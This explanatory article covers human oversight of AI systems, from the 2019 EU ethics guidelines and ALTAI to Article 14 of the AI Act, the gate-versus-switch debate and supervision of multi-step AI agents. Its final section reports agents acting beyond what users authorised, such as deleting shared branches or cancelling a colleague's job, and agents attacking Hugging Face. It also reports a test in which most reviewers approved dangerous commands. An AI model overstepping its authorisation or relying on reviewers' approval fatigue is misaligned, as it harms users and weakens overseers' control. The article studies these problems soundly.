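# Human agency and oversight as a requirement for AI systems

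## What the requirement says and where it comes from

Human agency and oversight is a requirement that expert bodies, governments and some lawmakers place on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Human oversight means that particular people have the task and the power to monitor a system, judge its outputs and intervene. Human agency means that people who use the system, or who live with its results, can still make informed choices in line with their own goals. The best-known statement of the requirement is the first of seven in the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group of the European Commission published in April 2019. The guidelines are not binding, but the European Union (EU) has since written a duty of human oversight into its AI Act. Related wording appears in texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and China.

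A company gets 400 applications for one post and uses an AI system to rank them. The system's user is a recruiter, who reads the top thirty applications and invites eight people to interview. The overseer is a manager in the personnel department who monitors how the system behaves over many vacancies and can have it corrected or switched off. The people affected are the applicants, most of whom never see the system. In a small firm, the recruiter may also be the overseer, and then has to question the same system they rely on to get through the applications quickly.

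These people need different things. The overseer needs figures on the system's behaviour and the authority to act on them. The recruiter needs to be able to disagree with the ranking, because a ranking influences whoever reads it. An applicant in place 250 has almost no chance, even though the recruiter could scroll down. The applicant needs to know that a system had a part in the decision, and needs someone to turn to if it went wrong. A measure that helps one of them may do nothing for the others. For example, a button for overriding the ranking doesn't help the applicant if the recruiter never presses it.

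### From two requirements to one

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and gave it nine months to deliver ethics guidelines. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the group's coordinator, describes 52 members from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations, who met nine times and argued about the risks of artificial general intelligence until the last hour of the last meeting. Oversight and autonomy were less contentious, but the group's view of how they relate changed during its work.

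The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The draft listed ten requirements in alphabetical order to stress that they had equal weight. Oversight and autonomy were separate items. "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)" dealt with the machine's freedom to act. The group wrote that systems with more autonomy need more testing and stricter governance, and that systems with a greater impact on society need more or earlier human intervention. Under the same item, someone who uses a system to help make decisions at work may deviate from its recommendation, so our recruiter could interview applicant number 250.

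"Respect for (& Enhancement of) Human Autonomy" dealt with individual freedom. The group worried about highly personalised products that steer people's choices by nudging them, as people increasingly leave decisions to search engines, navigation systems and virtual assistants. A system meant to help a user should support that user's own preferences, and the user's wellbeing, as the user defines it, should be central to how the system works. This requirement rested on an ethical principle of autonomy that gave consumers and users four rights: to decide whether AI systems make decisions about them, to know when they are dealing with such a system, to opt out, and to withdraw.

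The group then held a six-week consultation, which brought in more than 500 comments. According to Smuha, many commenters wanted the chapters to be better connected and more attention paid to context. The version of 8 April 2019 reduced the ten requirements to seven and merged the two items on autonomy into one, "Human agency and oversight". This requirement is based on the principle of respect for human autonomy, one of four principles in the final text. Under that principle, systems should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate people, and the division of work between people and machines should leave a real opportunity for human choice. The group treated oversight of the machine's work as a consequence of this principle.

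The draft based the need for oversight on the autonomy of the machine, while the final guidelines base it on the autonomy of people. For example, one sentence in the draft called for stricter testing and governance when a system was more autonomous. The final version of that sentence calls for them when humans can exercise less oversight over the system. The final wording is more useful to developers because it treats weak oversight as something to make up for by other means.

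The merger also obscures the difference between overseeing a system and protecting its users' autonomy. A shopping assistant may have a diligent overseer at the company that runs it and still push users towards purchases they would not have chosen, possibly because the overseer's job is to make sure it does. Conversely, a chess program that nobody oversees does not reduce its user's autonomy. All that remains of the draft's list of four rights is a provision, under the separate requirement of transparency, that people should know they are dealing with an AI system and should have the option of a human being instead where fundamental rights call for it.

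### The three parts of the final text

The requirement as adopted has three parts: fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight.

The part on fundamental rights applies before development begins. If a system could damage such rights, the organisation should assess the impact, ask whether it can reduce the risks or justify them as necessary in a democratic society, and set up a way for outsiders to report problems later. For the ranking system, the obvious right at stake is non-discrimination.

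The part of the requirement on human agency covers both the people who use an AI system and the people affected by its decisions. The European Commission's web page for its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sums up human agency as systems that "empower human beings, allowing them to make informed decisions". The guidelines themselves add that users should get the knowledge and tools to understand a system to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, to assess or challenge it for themselves. They also warn about subconscious influence and invoke the right under EU data protection law not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. In hiring, that right in practice belongs more to the applicant than to the recruiter who uses the system.

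The group defined three arrangements for human oversight and repeated the definitions in a later checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The arrangements are easiest to see in the recruiting case.

Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. For example, when a hiring system marks an applicant for rejection, the recruiter has a chance to stop the rejection before it goes out.

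Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design cycle and that they monitor its operation. In hiring, for example, the system sends rejections automatically, but the personnel manager helped set the criteria and reviews the results every month.

Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. The definition explicitly includes deciding not to use a system in a particular situation and being able to override its decisions. The company's management might let the system rank applicants for warehouse jobs but not for apprenticeships, or might stop using it altogether.

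Human-in-command concerns whether to use the system at all, so it can be combined with either of the other two and is not a stronger or weaker version of them. All three definitions describe what a person is able to do, not what they actually do. A recruiter who could stop each rejection, but approves 370 of them in an afternoon without opening a file, is still "in the loop" under the group's definition. The guidelines add that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. This is true of a spam filter or a system that detects card fraud in milliseconds. But the guidelines contain no test for when intervention is possible and desirable, and leave that to the organisation, with the general advice that the degree of oversight should depend on the area of application and the risk.

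### The requirement as a list of questions

The 2019 guidelines contained a trial version of the assessment list. The group had been reluctant to release it without testing it on real uses, but Smuha explains that the deadline made such tests impossible. Organisations tried the list out afterwards, from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and gave feedback through questionnaires, an online forum and fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. The revised list, ALTAI, came out on 17 July 2020.

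Its authors moved fundamental rights out of the requirement and into a separate impact assessment, which an organisation should carry out before it starts on the list. That assessment has questions on discrimination, children's rights, data protection and freedom of expression. What is left under "Human Agency and Oversight" is a set of questions on agency and a set on oversight. Among them, slightly shortened:

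- Could the system make its end-users rely on it too much, and are there procedures to prevent this?
- Do end-users and other people affected know that a decision, a piece of advice or an outcome is the result of an algorithm?
- If the system risks manipulating its users, what has the organisation done to reduce that risk?
- Have the people who oversee the system had specific training in how to exercise oversight?
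- Is there a "stop button", or a procedure for safely aborting an operation?

The list also includes questions about the risks of attachment and addiction from systems that imitate social contact. These questions were ahead of their time, because few people had formed an attachment to a chatbot in July 2020. Another question covers extra controls for systems that keep learning after release.

ALTAI's questions distinguish between the people in our example. ALTAI calls those who use the system "end-users" and those affected by its use "subjects". It identifies overseers by the arrangement they work in, and an organisation may tick more than one arrangement.

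The answers are weak evidence, though. Most of the questions are about whether a measure exists, and few are about whether it works. A company that shows its overseers a twenty-minute video can answer yes to the training question. Nobody outside the company has to see the answers, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI declined to guarantee that a system which passes the list complies with the seven requirements. The list's stated purpose was to provoke reflection in a team of developers, lawyers, managers and front-line staff, and it may well do that. A regulator or an applicant with a grievance would need stronger evidence, such as records of how often overseers changed a result.

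### The objection to "trustworthy AI"

Some of the sharpest early criticism was of the "trustworthy AI" framework that contained the requirement. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, responded to the consultation on the draft together with a group of ethicists from Swiss universities. In *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, Loi, Gießler and colleagues (2019) asked what the word "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", who is supposed to do the trusting, and whether the system or the people behind it should be trusted. They also rejected the draft's claim that people must trust AI before they can use it. People often use such services without knowing that AI is involved, or because they have no alternative.

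Their deeper argument was that trusting someone means being willing to rely on them without being able to check what they do, or without feeling the need to. If that is right, a programme for building trust conflicts with a programme for checking machines, because an overseer who trusts the ranking in this sense has stopped overseeing it.

Smuha notes the complaint that trust belongs between persons and makes no sense for a machine, and she points to a paragraph that the group added to the final version in response. It says that "trustworthy" applies to the whole setting of a system, including all the people and processes involved in developing, deploying and using it. This clarifies who is to be trusted but does not address the tension between trusting and checking. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), which accompanied its endorsement of the guidelines,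 again calls trust a "prerequisite", this time for a human-centric approach to AI.

The critics themselves probably supplied the best way to resolve the tension. Loi and colleagues wrote that most people will never have the skill or time to inspect an AI system, so their trust is well placed only if a more competent and more sceptical minority can inspect it. On that view, the applicant may trust the ranking because the overseer distrusts it enough to check it. The word "trustworthy" then does little harm, provided that oversight comes first and public trust depends on it. This view also makes access to information and protection for whistleblowers, both of which the critics asked for, as important as the stop button.

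They also had narrower complaints about autonomy. They thought it unrealistic to expect a system with one limited function to take account of its user's overall wellbeing, which economists have tried and failed to measure for a century. And they found a general right to opt out of automated treatment implausible, because it could let a person with a criminal record opt out of a lawful police search that uses an algorithm to narrow down suspects. These are good objections to the draft's wording, and the final text is more cautious on opting out.

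Critics also said that the whole exercise served industry. Loi and colleagues counted 24 business representatives among the 52 experts, compared with 17 academics and 5 members from civil society. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who was one of the experts, wrote of "ethical white-washing" when the final version came out, and said that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time. Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician, agreed with him. Both had a stake in the matter, because they had worked together on passages that were left out of the text. Smuha counters that the group adopted the document by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and that every member signed it without using the right to add a dissenting opinion. She adds that, on the most disputed points, members often did not divide according to the interests they represented.

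Consensus is a weaker defence of the guidelines than it sounds, because a rule that prevents any faction from imposing a sentence also makes it easy to block one. But later events weakened the criticism that the guidelines were a substitute for law. The Commission had asked for a non-binding text, and in June 2019 the same experts recommended that it consider mandatory duties, including oversight before deployment, for systems that could significantly affect people's lives, and the AI Act followed.

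### How other instruments put it

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 as recommendations to governments and to those who build and run AI systems. The original version included a capacity for "human determination" as a safeguard for human rights. The 2024 revision replaced this with "human agency and oversight", the pair of terms used in Europe. The revised principles also call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that threatens to cause undue harm.

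UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, emphasizes responsibility. It must always be possible to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. People may hand over control in limited contexts, but the decision to do so stays with them, and as a rule they should not hand over decisions about life and death. UNESCO also includes oversight by the public as well as by individuals, which the EU's three arrangements leave little room for.

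The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, chose a treaty. Ó Fathaigh (2019) reported in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that its foreign ministers had agreed in May 2019 to examine whether a legal framework was feasible. The resulting Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. The EU guidelines combine human agency and oversight in one requirement, but the Convention puts them in separate articles. One obliges states to protect human dignity and individual autonomy, and the other pairs oversight with transparency. The wording is loose, so states must have "adequate" oversight requirements that suit the context and the risks, but they decide for themselves what an overseer must be able to do.

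China's Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which a government advisory committee issued in September 2021, contain the boldest wording of the four. Under the norms, humans should have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction with an AI system at any time, and to halt a system's operation at any time. The right to withdraw resembles one that the European experts included in their draft and later dropped. The norms assign these rights to "humans" in general. In the recruiting case, however, the recruiter can close the program and management can switch it off, while an applicant who wants to withdraw from the ranking can apparently only withdraw the application. The norms are also ethical guidance and carry no penalties of their own.

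### What is binding now

The EU now has both voluntary guidelines and a binding law on human oversight. The EU AI Act's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI* recalls the 2019 guidelines and describes their seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles", with human agency and oversight listed first. The binding duty is in Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk fields include recruitment, credit scoring and education.

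That duty does not apply yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU institutions signed the regulation on 8 July 2026 and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline of 2 August. Guides and company web pages from before that summer still give the old deadline for high-risk systems. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new dates.

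| Rule in the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques | 2 February 2025 | unchanged, in force |
| Duty to tell users that they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, in force |
| High-risk duties, including human oversight, for stand-alone systems (recruitment, credit scoring, education) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
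| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (medical devices, toys, lifts) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The parts of the Act that protect agency therefore came first. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duty to inform helps our applicant less, since she does not interact with the system that ranks her. For now, her main protection is the data protection rules on automated decisions, which are separate from the AI Act.

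The official reasons for the delay are that the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. Lawmakers still chose fixed dates rather than tying them to the standards, so Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. A transitional rule may matter more than the dates, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin to apply falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. If a provider brings a ranking system to market before 2 December 2027 and leaves its design largely unchanged, a private employer could use it for years without the human oversight duty ever applying.

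## The power to override, reverse or stop a system

People who call for human oversight often want someone to be able to intervene at any point. In practice, a person can intervene at four points. They can decline to use the system, approve its output before the output takes effect, interrupt the system while it is running, or reverse the result afterwards. These interventions differ in the resources they require and the harm they can prevent, and the EU AI Act treats them differently.

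### Four points of intervention

The company in the recruiting example can first intervene before anyone opens the program, by choosing not to use it for a particular vacancy. If the vacancy is for a sign-language interpreter and the system was trained on data from office jobs, the personnel manager can decide to have people read all the applications. No one has been harmed at this point, but the manager has to know in advance where the system is weak.

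If the company does use the system, it can require approval for each rejection. The system ranks the 400 applicants and proposes to reject 370 of them, but no rejection goes out until the recruiter confirms it. At two minutes per file, the recruiter would read for more than twelve hours to fill one vacancy, which is roughly the work the company bought the system to avoid. In some cases there is good reason to do this work anyway. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), treats the time before an output takes effect as critical, because a person can still prevent the harm.

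Suppose a manager notices, midway through a hiring round, that the system ranks almost everyone with a career gap in the bottom half, and she stops it. The pending rejections are not sent. But new applications keep arriving and the closing date stays the same, so someone has to read them.

The last possibility is to reverse the decision. A rejected applicant complains, the recruiter finds that the system misread her foreign diploma, and he puts her back on the list. This works well if the interviews haven't started. If the company has already hired someone, it can apologise and consider her for the next vacancy, but it can't give her this job without taking it from somebody else. Other decisions are easier or harder to undo. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes a bank whose system blocks suspicious transactions, which an analyst can review and unblock. The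 EDPS mentions systems that pick out people for arrest and search. An officer who checks the match afterwards can release the suspect but can't undo the arrest.

Companies that can't review every decision often review a sample afterwards. The EDPS warns that this finds errors only after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may have no remedy. A small sample can also miss every error. If the system wrongly rejected ten of the 370 applicants and the manager checks twenty rejections at random, she will more likely than not find none of them.

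The European Commission was considering most of these options before it drafted the law. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace them to its 2020 White Paper, which listed approval in advance, review afterwards, and live monitoring with the power to disable the system. The White Paper also listed limits that designers set beforehand, so that the system hands a decision to a person under certain conditions. For example, the ranking system could hand over any file with a qualification it doesn't recognise. This needs an explicit mechanism, because a system may register no uncertainty even when a case is far beyond what it can handle.

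### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the article as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies, can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The term matters because, as Griesel and Matschak point out, the Commission's first proposal gave oversight to the system's "user", which could be a company. Because the duty concerns design, a provider whose ranking system offers no way to see or change a pending rejection has probably breached it, even if its customers are attentive.

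Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. The Act doesn't explain how to measure any of these. Griesel and Matschak argue that Article 14 leaves little room for light oversight, because it applies only to systems that the Act already classes as high-risk. That is a fair reading of the law's purpose, but the high-risk class is broad. It includes software that sorts applications for a summer job, and a provider of such software will surely argue that its context calls for less oversight.

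The same paragraph provides for two kinds of measures. Under point (a), the provider builds measures into the system where this is technically feasible. Under point (b), the provider identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider may use either kind or both. In the recruiting case, a built-in measure might be a screen on which the recruiter can change a result, and a measure for the deployer might be a rule that a named manager reviews the rankings every month. The deployer's overseers can do only what the software lets them do, so they depend heavily on the provider to choose the right measures and build them well. Griesel and Matschak therefore read the provider's duty as also covering later versions, since an update could otherwise undo the oversight that the original design allowed.

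Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Some of its points concern competence, such as understanding the system and interpreting its output. Under point (d), an overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act doesn't define these last three verbs, but the recruiting case suggests a natural reading. The recruiter disregards the ranking when he phones applicant number 250 anyway. He overrides it when he changes a pending rejection into an invitation, and he reverses it when he withdraws a rejection that has already gone out.

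Point (d) therefore covers declining, overriding and reversing, but it does not make approval compulsory. Griesel and Matschak observe that the White Paper's option of human validation before an output takes effect did not become a requirement, and that the text even leaves open whether oversight must happen in real time. As far as Article 14 is concerned, a system may send out rejections by itself, provided that an overseer can step in and undo them. (Data protection law may still object.)

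Under point (e), an overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The requirement of a safe state was added later. The Commission's proposal required only a means of interruption, and critics objected that switching off some systems could do harm. Griesel and Matschak give the example of a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery.

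The European Parliament wanted an exception wherever human interference would increase the risk or impair the system's performance. The final text left that out, which Griesel and Matschak find hard to understand. The omission seems defensible, however. Many providers believe their system outperforms the people who watch it, and the exception would have given them an argument for leaving out the stop procedure. The words "safe state" already cover the surgical case, and "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves some room for other cases.

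Article 14 requires approval in advance only in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The EDPS describes two ways to organise such a check. In a sequential check, the second person reviews the first person's conclusion. In a parallel check, each person judges the case without knowing what the other decided, so the first judgement can't influence the second. The word "separately" suggests a parallel check, but the paragraph doesn't forbid showing the second person the first person's conclusion.

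The two-person rule in paragraph 5 has a wide exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force can't grant itself this exception, because it has to be based in law. But a false match in these fields can lead to someone losing their liberty or their right to stay in a country, so the strictest rule in the article may not apply where people need it most.

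### When a halt is not a safe state

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that a system can be unsafe even when it has stopped. The cut affected 130,000 homes and businesses and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for human confirmation before crossing.

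Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit traffic lights that day. But the outage caused a spike in the cars' requests for confirmation, and the resulting backlog delayed responses, which added to congestion on already jammed streets. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. Mobile networks had also failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that after an earthquake or during a fire, hundreds of frozen cars could block the emergency services.

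A stationary car is usually safe, but not in a junction. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. A car parked at the kerb is safe, but it has to drive there first, and a stop button that simply cut the power would have left the cars where they were. There is also a risk that a stop command sent over a mobile network may not arrive.

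The incident also shows a general weakness of human approval. A company staffs its control room for ordinary days, so it can have too few people to answer when many requests arrive at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. They failed when one event caused a large part of the fleet to need an answer at the same moment. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more information about outages so that they can cross "more decisively", which probably means they will ask people for confirmation less often.

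The safe state for a halted system depends on its task. The ranking system can simply keep rejections on hold and leave the applications available for people to read. Stopping an insulin pump, however, leaves the patient without insulin. A system that pays out family benefits should probably keep paying the last approved amounts when someone halts it, because the families still have rent to pay.

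### What designers and employers have to provide

A stop procedure therefore needs a fallback. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 that grew out of the country's pilot scheme for testing the Act with companies. The guide recommends that every high-risk system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for restoring the process the system supported. Immediate deactivation is a poor fit for a moving taxi, but the continuity plan is sound advice. Companies tend to forget the cost of keeping enough staff to carry out such a plan. An employer that let two of its three recruiters go after buying the ranking system would have too few people to take over if it stopped the system.

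Overseers also need logs. AESIA wants the system to record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action that the responsible person finally took. Comparing the two shows how often people disagree with the system. Logs also make it possible to reverse past decisions. If the manager stops the system in November because of the problem with career gaps, she needs to find everyone it has turned down for that reason since it went live.

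Actions should be reversible for as long as possible. The designer of the ranking system could hold each rejection for three days before sending it, and keep rejected files intact until the new employee has started work. The delay puts almost no burden on the company, and an applicant whose rejection is reversed within those three days is no worse off than one the system approved. Some actions can't be reversed, such as a dose of insulin that a patient has already injected.

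The authority to override a system without penalty has to come from the employer, not the system's designer. The EDPS argues that operators have real power over a system only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding it. In Poland, for example, the public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Job centre advisers could formally override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

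In 2020, the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Overriding is also risky for the individual. A recruiter who rejects the top-ranked candidate is solely responsible if the replacement turns out badly, whereas one who follows the ranking can point to it if the result is bad. The EDPS suggests that operators might have to explain why they rejected an output. This produces useful data but adds to the pressure to agree, because agreeing involves less paperwork. A fairer procedure would ask for a short reason in a random selection of cases, whether or not the recruiter followed the ranking.

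### Whether a person must approve every decision

The 2019 guidelines allow less human oversight of an AI system if it has more testing and stricter governance, in a passage quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. They do not go as far as the strongest reading of the requirement, under which no decision should take effect until a person has approved it.

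Automatic emergency braking in a car is a good case for relying on testing in place of human oversight. Nobody can approve a braking manoeuvre in the fraction of a second available, so the manufacturer has to test the system on a track beforehand. An employer that wants the ranking system to send rejections automatically could first run it on past vacancies and compare its choices with those of experienced recruiters. But the guidelines don't say how much testing makes up for a given loss of oversight, and a company that decides this for itself is likely to choose a standard that suits it. It helps that the guidelines also expect public enforcers to be able to exercise oversight. *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a summary by the think tank cep, includes this point.

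Requiring human approval for every decision has drawbacks besides the cost. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) accept in *AI and Human Oversight* that human review can delay urgent decisions, such as those in medical emergencies. Repeated approvals also make reviewers less attentive, and AI agents that request permission for step after step make this problem much worse. Most importantly, an approval is only a meaningful check if the person giving it might have refused.

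### The gate and the switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that "in the loop" and "on the loop" are confusing because they describe where a person stands, when the important question is what the person causes. In their taxonomy, a person's role is constitutive if the process can't produce an effective decision without them. It is corrective if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

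The recruiter is a gate if no rejections go out while he is off sick, and a switch if they go out as usual.

A recruiter who has two days to veto each rejection is in the loop by the 2019 definitions, but Baum and Laux classify his role as corrective because the rejection goes out if he does nothing. They also find this distinction in a scale of automation from 2000. The human's role changes completely between level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time, but the scale presents this change as one more step towards automation.

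An overseer can correct a system at different times. They may watch it live and stop a decision before it takes effect, or study the logs every week and change how it handles future cases. They may also set limits in advance and adjust them with experience. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car in which one person has several of these roles. The driver's role in lane changes is constitutive, because the driver must confirm each one. The car chooses its own route, but the driver can override it. Emergency braking is too fast for live correction, so the driver can at most adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

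Baum and Laux also argue that human oversight in the legal sense is always corrective. A person who has to click "approve" before anything happens is a component of the process rather than its overseer, and the click may satisfy a formal requirement without involving any judgement. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor the process and positioned to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They conclude that a well-run corrective arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better than the sign-off that the wording of the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions seems to require.

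The recruiting case makes this somewhat plausible. A recruiter who confirms 370 rejections in an afternoon doesn't protect any of the applicants. A manager who doesn't confirm individual rejections, but sees the figures for all vacancies and can hold back a whole batch, might discover the pattern with career gaps, which no single file would reveal. But she is much less likely to notice the one applicant whose diploma the system misread.

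### The case against relying on correction

Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, gives nearly the opposite advice. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It advises against human-on-the-loop arrangements because harm to someone's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In its examples, a doctor validates or adjusts each insulin dose the system proposes before the patient takes it, and an official sets the amount of aid for each family individually. Kandikatla and Radeljić likewise reserve on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems.

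This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "on the loop". AESIA uses the term for intervention after the system has acted, while Baum and Laux also include a person who can veto a decision before it takes effect. A three-day hold on rejections, during which a person could veto them, would address much of AESIA's concern. But the insulin example still shows a risk of relying on a veto. If the doctor misses the veto period, the patient gets the wrong dose, whereas a missed approval leaves the patient waiting and able to telephone about the delay.

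The comparison is also uneven. Baum and Laux compare a well-run switch with an approval gate where someone rubber-stamps decisions, so the switch does better. They don't compare it with a recruiter who has time to read the files and is free to disagree. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiment comparing the two arrangements. Their claim that correction "may" protect better is reasonable, but a company that cited it to justify abolishing approvals to save money would be making a much stronger claim.

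Enforcement is also difficult because a regulator can easily check whether someone approved a decision, but can much less easily establish that an overseer was prepared and able to intervene, particularly if she never did. Baum and Laux concede that there is no settled threshold for how much an overseer must reduce the risk. Their taxonomy also has no obvious place for reversing a single decision after it has taken effect. They describe later review mainly as a way to improve future decisions, which does little to help the applicant with the foreign diploma.

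An overseer has to stay alert to a process she takes no part in, and the EDPS notes that vigilance declines when errors are rare. In a small firm, the recruiter who approves rejections may also be the only possible overseer, so he would be checking a process he takes part in. Baum and Laux suggest that, in that case, someone independent should review the overall pattern of decisions, and the software should flag cases where the recruiter's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

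The choice between a gate and a switch should probably depend on what happens when the person does nothing. With a gate, the system doesn't act, which is the right default for an insulin dose or an arrest, where waiting is usually safer than a mistake. In San Francisco, however, waiting was the danger. Rejections fall in between, and the employer can treat some differently from others. The recruiter could approve the fifty rejections closest to the cut-off, which takes under two hours at two minutes each, while the manager monitors the other 320 and can hold them back for three days.

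## Intervening in AI agents that act in many steps

The ranking system produces one list per vacancy, and the recruiter can study it for as long as he likes before anyone gets a rejection. An AI agent pursues a task through many actions, often with access to email, databases and payment services. Suppose the company replaces the ranking system with an agent and tells it to fill the post. The agent reads the applications, writes to referees, buys job advertisements, books interviews and sends the rejections. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. It is easy to see how an overseer could do this with a single list, but the agent may produce thousands of outputs in an afternoon, and it has acted on most of them before anyone reads about them.

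Some of these actions are irreversible. If the agent asks an applicant's current boss for a reference, and the boss didn't know she was looking for another job, no later correction helps her. The email also looks harmless, because it is the same polite request the agent sent to thirty other referees.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents with Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing software. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a program, and it tried to delete the ones on the shared server too. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Anthropic comments that such actions look like reasonable problem-solving that went beyond what the user authorised.

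Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. The recruiting agent is allowed to read salary data and to post documents in a folder that the interview panel shares. If it reads the data and then posts it there, the panel learns what everyone in the department earns. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) treats this as the new difficulty in approving agents' actions, since the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

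### How far an agent gets before it stops

The number of actions an agent completes before a halt depends on its speed and on how long people take to react:

actions completed = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + seconds to stop)

Suppose the recruiting agent starts rejecting people it should have invited, at one action a second. The manager needs four minutes to notice and one minute to decide. Even if the stop is instant, the agent takes 300 actions first. A better stop button would hardly help, because most of the delay comes before anyone presses it. An alarm that cut the time to notice to thirty seconds would reduce the total from 300 to 90. Without the alarm, slowing the agent to one action every ten seconds would reduce the total to 30, while running ten agents at the original speed would raise it to 3,000.

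The damage depends on how many of the 300 actions someone can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its technology. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, which would mean two or three out of 300. But an average over all agents is a poor guide to one that is going wrong. If the recruiting agent is sending rejections, all 300 actions are emails that applicants may already have read.

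Noticing can also take much longer than four minutes. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were the likely source. By then, halting the agents could only prevent further attacks.

### Approving every action

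Requiring a person to approve each action removes much of the reason for having an agent. If an agent takes 3,600 actions in an hour and each approval takes ten seconds, someone would need ten hours to approve them all.

In practice, users approve almost every action an agent proposes. For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic at first reported that they accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. Most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so these rates don't prove carelessness.

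In a test described in the same Anthropic publication, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and, in each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

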